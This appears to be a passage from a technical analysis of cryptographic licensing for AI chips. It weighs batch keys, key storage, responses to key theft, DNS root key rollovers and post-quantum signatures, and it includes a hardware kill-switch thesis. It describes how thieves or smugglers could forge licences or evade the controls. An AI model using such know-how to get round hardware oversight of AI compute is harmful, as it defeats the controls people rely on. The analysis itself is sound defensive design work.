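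Batch keys replace a rare disaster with frequent small losses, but the average damage stays the same. If a single key for all one million chips has a 1% chance of theft each year, an average of 10,000 chips are exposed a year. With 125 keys at the same risk, there are an average of 1.25 thefts a year, each exposing 8,000 chips, so the average is also 10,000. The chance of at least one theft in a given year rises to 72%, but a thief is very unlikely to get every key.

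Each added key is one more that the authority can lose. If it backs up every key in five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, the chance of losing a particular key is about 1 in 100,000 a year on the earlier assumptions. With 125 keys, the chance of losing at least one in a year is about 1 in 800. Replacing the 8,000 chips that depended on a lost key would cost $500 million to $600 million at the server prices above. To test every backup once a year, the authority would have to restore a key about every three days, and its staff would be tempted to skip some tests.

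All these figures assume that the thefts are independent. If the authority keeps all 125 keys in one HSM, a thief who can copy one can probably copy the rest. In 2023 an extortion group stole and published files from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, including private keys for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that lets a computer start only with firmware its maker has signed. The security firm Binarly counted more than a hundred MSI products that depended on the leaked keys. MSI had used several keys instead of one, but this did little to limit the damage because the thieves took them together.

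Keeping 125 keys apart is difficult because every batch needs licences every day, so in Petrie's design all the keys would have to be in live modules. Few authorities could run 125 independent sites. Five organisations with 25 keys each would be more practical, but a thief who broke into one could expose 200,000 chips. If each batch has a root key that certifies replaceable issuing keys, as described in the previous section, the root keys can at least stay in separate safes.

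### Putting a different key in each batch

Petrie's preference for mask ROM makes batch keys harder to use. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a mask, and the public key is part of the pattern, so a new key needs a new version of at least one mask. A mask for the H100 cannot carry several keys side by side, because the chip is so large that each exposure prints only one.

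The expense is tolerable. Mask prices are confidential, but if a replacement cost $300,000, 125 of them would cost $37.5 million, or $37.50 per chip. The work is a bigger problem, because the factory would have to change masks between batches and somebody would have to check that each new mask had the right key. A mistake would mean that nobody could sign licences for a batch of 8,000 chips.

The factory could instead write the key after manufacture, using antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. Every chip could then have its own key without a new mask. Each security block would need its own copy, because an attacker who replaced the key in a shared central store would replace it for the whole chip. To save space, each block can store a 256-bit hash of the public key and receive the key itself with each licence. A thousand blocks would then need 256,000 antifuses.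 Petrie prefers mask ROM because writing the key after manufacture brings back the risk of a wrong key.

Fuses let the maker choose a key late in manufacturing, but the maker may not be able to change it afterwards. With Boot Guard, the computer maker permanently burns a hash of its public key into fuses in Intel's hardware before selling the machine. After the leak, MSI could create new keys for new products, but the machines it had already sold would still accept firmware signed with the old ones.

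A third option is to build all 125 public keys into every chip and use a few fuses to select one. The list would take 8,000 bytes. At roughly one transistor per bit, that is 64,000 transistors, more than the 40,000 in Petrie's whole security block. With a hash tree, like the one described earlier for nonces, the chip would store only a 32-byte root instead of the list. The licence would include the batch's public key and seven hashes that prove that key's position in the tree. The block would check that this position matches the batch number in its fuses.

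This design needs only one set of masks, and nobody at the factory can install a key of their own. But an attacker who has stolen the key to one batch might burn extra fuses in a chip from another batch to change its batch number. The designer can prevent this by using nine fuses and burning exactly four in every chip. That gives 126 possible batch numbers, and burning a fifth fuse makes the number invalid.

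| | Adding keys after the design is final | Who could install a wrong key | Changing the key in a finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key in mask ROM | Needs a new mask | Someone who alters the design or mask | Impossible |
| A new mask for each batch | One for each new mask | Someone who alters the design or any of the masks | Impossible |
| Key hash in antifuses | As many as the authority wants | Anyone who controls the writing of the fuses | Only if the designer provided for a second key |
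| Fuses select a built-in key | Needs a new mask | Someone at the factory could select the wrong batch, but not add a key | Only if the designer included spares |

The built-in list seems the best compromise if the authority can decide at the start how many keys it will need. It must create all of them before the factory makes the first mask, and then keep the keys for later batches safe, perhaps for years.

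A wrong key can stay in use for a long time even without an attacker. In July 2024 Binarly disclosed PKfail, a fault in firmware dating from 2012 to 2024 on hundreds of computer models from makers including Dell, HP and Lenovo. The firmware supplier AMI had provided test keys as placeholders, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and the makers had shipped them in finished products. Anyone with the private half of such a key can get past the computer's Secure Boot check, and one private half had leaked online.

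Computer makers could correct PKfail with firmware updates because the affected keys are in rewritable memory, but a placeholder key in mask ROM would be permanent. An authority that rehearses its key ceremony with dummy keys should check that the final design files contain the real key and none of the dummy keys it has ever used.

### Several keys on one chip

The chip described earlier, whose blocks form three groups that each trust a different key, protects against key theft better than batch keys do. A thief needs all three keys to gain anything, but losing any one key stops every chip.

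Batch keys and several keys per chip protect against different failures, and the authority can combine them. Suppose there are 16 keys, and half the blocks on each chip trust one key and the other half trust another. There are 120 possible pairs, so the authority can divide a million chips into 120 batches of about 8,300. The table compares the number of chips at risk under each arrangement.

| | Chips exposed if a thief gets one key | Chips exposed if he gets two | Chips stopped if the authority loses one key |
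|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all chips | 1,000,000 | – | 1,000,000 |
| 125 batch keys | 8,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Three keys, all needed by every chip | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 16 keys, a different pair for each batch | 0 | 8,300 | 125,000 |

With pairs, the authority guards 16 keys instead of 125 batch keys. At a 1% yearly risk of theft per key, the chance that a thief can run at least one batch falls from 72% to about 1%. But losing one key stops an eighth of the chips, so pairs suit an authority that has good backups and worries more about theft than loss. Pairs still depend on keeping the keys apart, because a thief who takes them all can run every chip.

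### Blocks that hold a secret

Petrie would mix symmetric blocks with the main kind. Each symmetric block shares a secret with the authority. The block sends a nonce, the authority encrypts it with that block's secret, and the block checks the answer by doing the same calculation.

For this type of block, Petrie cites an encryption circuit of 20 square micrometres on an older manufacturing process. That must be a mistake, because only a few dozen logic gates would fit in that area and the smallest published circuits of this kind need about 2,000. His conclusion still holds, because if a version protected against eavesdropping took 6,000 gates, 10,000 copies of the circuit would use about 0.3% of the transistors in a chip like the H100.

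The blocks without cryptography become weaker with use, because each monthly licence reveals 50 of their 10,000 secret bits. After about 100 licences, an attacker who had kept them all might know half the secret. He would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence, which would take roughly a year at one guess a second.

That estimate applies if the attacker keeps guessing at a single nonce. If a restart produces a new one, he will sometimes get a nonce that requires mostly bits he already knows. With half the secret exposed and two seconds per attempt, he would need about six weeks on average to forge a licence for one block. A secret of 20,000 bits would raise that to around a thousand years, so the designer should choose the longer secret.

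Both types of block require a large database of secrets. For a million chips with a thousand blocks of each type, the 10,000-bit secrets would add 1.25 terabytes (2.5 terabytes for the longer version) to the 32 gigabytes of symmetric ones. The authority can't lock the database in a safe, as it can a backup of a signing key, because it consults the database for every licence and adds to it whenever the factory makes more chips. The factory also handles the secrets when it writes them into the chips, so a thief could steal them there too. And if each chip needs all its types of block, losing the database would stop the chips just as losing a signing key would.

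The authority could avoid the database by calculating each block's secret from one master key and the block's identity number. The master key would be easy to back up, but anyone who stole it could calculate the secret of every block of this type.

This happened to HDCP, an Intel system that protects video on its way from a player to a screen. Each device has its own secret keys, which the licensing body calculated from a master table of 1,600 numbers. In September 2010 someone posted the table online, and Intel confirmed that it worked. HDCP could revoke individual devices. Discs carried a list of compromised ones, and players would not send video to any device on the list. But anyone with the master table could calculate keys for a new device that was not listed.

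The leak need not have involved a break-in. In 2001 researchers had shown that the secrets of about 40 devices could be enough to reconstruct the table, because HDCP calculated those secrets from it by simple addition. A modern key-derivation method would prevent that reconstruction, but not the theft of the master key itself. Intel argued that pirates would have to build their own chips to use the table. A year later, researchers in Bochum used it with a programmable circuit board instead, for about €200. Later versions of HDCP use different cryptography, but some equipment already sold could not switch to it.

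*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, also proposes storing a secret on the chip. The chip runs by default, but a trusted outside monitor can send a 64-byte message to stop or slow it. A small circuit scans data on its way to memory for this message, checks it with the stored secret, and uses a counter to reject old messages. Forzani built and tested the circuit in design code for two GPUs. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area and check a message in about 1,376 clock cycles, or under a microsecond at 2 GHz.

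One of Petrie's ECDSA blocks also takes up less than a millionth of an H100, so the saving in area would not by itself justify storing a secret. The designs differ mainly in what happens when a secret is lost or stolen. If the authority lost the secret in Forzani's design, the chips would keep running, but the authority could no longer stop them. A thief with the secret could shut down other people's chips. If every chip used the same secret, someone who extracted it from one chip could shut down all the others, so a large deployment would need a separate secret for each chip and a database to hold them.

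### Responding to a theft

If inspectors find an undeclared data centre full of working chips, the authority should first check whether somebody has copied a key. Investigators can recover a licence from the site, see which public key it matches and look for the licence in the signing log. If the licence is in the log, somebody has misused the authority's own module or obtained the licence by a false application, and a new key would not solve the problem. If a valid licence is missing from the log, somebody has most likely copied the key, although an intruder might also have altered the log. Staff should preserve the signing module as evidence instead of resetting it. If the chips have no valid licences, the owner has probably defeated the security blocks physically.

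The authority should then phase out the stolen key, because abandoning it at once would disable only honest owners' chips. It can immediately stop the factory from making or shipping more chips that accept licences signed with the key, since the thief could sell licences for them. Existing owners will need licences signed with the stolen key until their chips switch to another, or indefinitely if their chips have no other key.

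The next task is to identify every affected chip. This is simple if the authority has recorded each chip's batch and owner since manufacture, but those records are difficult to reconstruct later. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. The chips' location may be unknown even when their owner is known. An effort to catalogue large data centres accounted for only 15% of the total.

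Koopmanschap and Barten add that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (around 10,000 H100s) but might miss smaller ones. With batches of 8,000, a thief with one key could keep all his chips in a building below that limit. Batch keys therefore keep the thief's operation small, which also makes it easier to hide.

### Moving honest owners to a new key

How the authority replaces a stolen key depends on where the chips store the matching public key. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip maker can release firmware with a new public key. Once the owner raises the chip's rollback counter, the chip refuses the old firmware that trusts the stolen key. Petrie suggests that the chip report the counter's value in a signed message, so the authority can confirm that the owner has raised it.

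Before raising the counter, the owner should check that the new firmware accepts a licence signed with the new key, because raising it prevents a return to the old version even if the new one is faulty. If the thief also has the chip maker's firmware signing key, the maker must revoke that key too.

An update can't replace a key in mask ROM, but the designer can provide spares. Each block could have a second public key and a fuse that sets which key the block accepts. After a theft, the authority would sign an order with the spare private key, and the block would burn the fuse and stop accepting the old key. The order must not depend on the stolen key, because the thief could also sign orders with it.

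A spare also helps if the authority loses the first key. But it doubles the number of keys to protect, since a thief who stole the spare could switch any chip he owned to it. The authority should give the spare to different custodians and require more of them to approve its use. It would also need another spare to recover from a second theft.

Switching to a new key protects only chips that receive the order to switch. A smuggler will not pass the order on, so his chips will keep accepting the stolen key. Switching honest owners' chips is still worthwhile, because nobody could then use the stolen key to license those chips if they were later stolen or if the authority refused their owners a licence.

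Some owners will delay switching to the new key or refuse to. Petrie suggests that governments could require firmware updates by law, or make them a condition of easier export approval for future purchases. Chip makers could make the warranty depend on them. The authority can apply more pressure by setting a date after which it stops signing with the old key. Honest owners who miss the date will notice when their chips stop. If a chip that has not switched is still running after its last licence should have expired, its owner is probably using forged licences, and inspectors have good reason to visit.

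Inspectors who find such chips can seize them or cut their power. One of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would require hardware to stay switched off, with continuous verification, wherever inspectors could not establish what it was doing. The authority or the chip maker could offer honest owners new chips in exchange for those that have no spare key. Replacing a whole batch would cost as much after a theft as after the loss of its key, but the old chips would still work after a theft, so the exchange could be spread over several years.

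### Two changes of the DNS root key

The people who manage the DNS root key have more experience than most of replacing a key that devices around the world already trust. They have done it twice, in 2018 and in October 2026, both times as planned maintenance rather than in response to a theft.

Resolvers, the servers that look up internet addresses for users, store the root's public key. IANA first publishes a new key alongside the old one and uses the old key to sign both. If a resolver finds the new key published continuously for at least 30 days, it adds it to its trusted keys. IANA can then sign with the new key, revoke the old one and later delete it. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the latest key was published on 11 January 2025, 21 months before its first use. Many resolvers also receive new keys through ordinary software updates, which helps those that were switched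 off during the waiting period.

The first change was due in October 2017, but ICANN postponed it for a year because reports from resolvers suggested that some had not picked up the new key. ESNOG's *Rotación 2026 de la llave raíz del DNS* says that some software could check signatures but not change keys, and that a medium-sized Irish internet provider had visible problems. Before the second change, ICANN found that more than 95% of the resolvers reporting their status had adopted the new key. According to JPRS, ICANN announced four days after the switch that the change had gone to plan, but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems.

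When an authority changes a key by choice, it could copy the long overlap, the measurements and the willingness to postpone, but it should not expect the same results after a theft. A resolver that misses the change stops working properly, so its operator has every reason to fix it. A smuggler has a reason to avoid the change, because a smuggled chip works only if it keeps the old key. If 5% of a million chips had not adopted a new key, 50,000 would still accept the stolen one.

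The 30-day wait would not protect chips either. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that someone who published a false root key would have to keep control of the system for over a month before resolvers trusted the key, giving others time to notice it. On a smuggled chip, only the smuggler would see the false key, and the blocks could not measure a month.

Regular practice makes changing a key less risky. ICANN said in slides for DNS-OARC, a research group of DNS operators, that it intended to replace the root key every three years. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the old key's deletion for 29 April and the creation of the next key for the following day. Once IANA has deleted the old key at both sites, it no longer has to guard that key. A licence authority could delete an old key only when no honest owner's chip still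 depended on it.

### Quantum computers and hardwired ECDSA

Someone with a large enough quantum computer could steal an ECDSA key by calculating it from the public key, which anyone can read out of a chip. The mathematician Peter Shor described the method in 1994. HSMs, safes and key ceremonies would offer no protection because the thief would not need access to the stored key, and the authority would have no break-in to detect.

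No publicly known quantum computer can do this. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could find a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. That is far more qubits than current machines have, but far fewer than earlier estimates required. Batch keys would only slow the attacker, who could find all 125 in less than a day at ten minutes each.

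Switching to a spare ECDSA key would not help for long either. If the chip stored only a hash of the spare public key, an attacker with a quantum computer could not derive the private key from the hash. But the authority would have to reveal the public key with the first licence it signed using the spare, and the attacker could then start deriving the private key from it.

The lasting remedy is a different signature algorithm, but switching is harder for a hardwired chip than for the DNS. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) points out that the October change of the DNS root key kept the same algorithm. Hackaday expects the next major change to introduce a quantum-resistant one. IANA can make that change because operators can update their resolvers' software, but the circuit in a security block can only check ECDSA signatures.

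NIST published two quantum-resistant signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. Petrie wrote in 2025 that quantum-resistant public-key algorithms were still under review, but that was true of only some of them. ML-DSA relies on mathematical problems about grids of points called lattices, while SLH-DSA relies only on hashes. Neither needs the counter that makes keys for stateful signatures hard to back up.

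A draft NIST timetable from November 2024 would end approval of ECDSA after 2035. Chip designers have less time than that date suggests. If a company starts designing a chip in 2027, sells it from 2029 to 2031, and customers use each unit for five years, the last units sold will still need licences in 2036.

Both new standards have larger signatures than ECDSA, whose public keys and signatures are 64 bytes each:

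| | Public key | Signature | Main difficulty in a security block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA, smallest standard version | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | Needs a few kilobytes of working memory |
| SLH-DSA, smallest standard version | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Needs many hash calculations for each check |

Three kilobytes of working memory would take about 147,000 transistors, nearly four times as many as Petrie's entire block. SLH-DSA looks better suited to mask ROM. Its public key is half the size of an ECDSA key, and the block needs little more than a hash circuit, because it can process the signature piece by piece as it arrives. However, making a signature takes about two million hash calculations. A single server could sign once for each chip at Petrie's rate of renewal, but signing for every block would take roughly a thousand servers.

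Large signatures are a serious problem for the DNS because they can exceed the usual size of a reply. Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* reports that Cloudflare began checking quantum-resistant signatures on its public resolver only in September 2026, and that full protection needs support all the way up to the root. Licences travel as files, so they have no such limit. A thousand separate SLH-DSA signatures would total about eight megabytes per chip at each renewal, while a single signature shared through a hash tree would take only eight kilobytes.

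Petrie's symmetric blocks would also withstand quantum attacks, because the best known attack on a 256-bit secret would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A cautious designer could combine them with SLH-DSA blocks, or keep some ECDSA blocks in case someone finds a flaw in the newer standard's implementation. An attacker would then have to defeat every type of block. However, the authority would have to keep every key and secret safe for the life of the chip, because losing any one of them would stop the chip from working.
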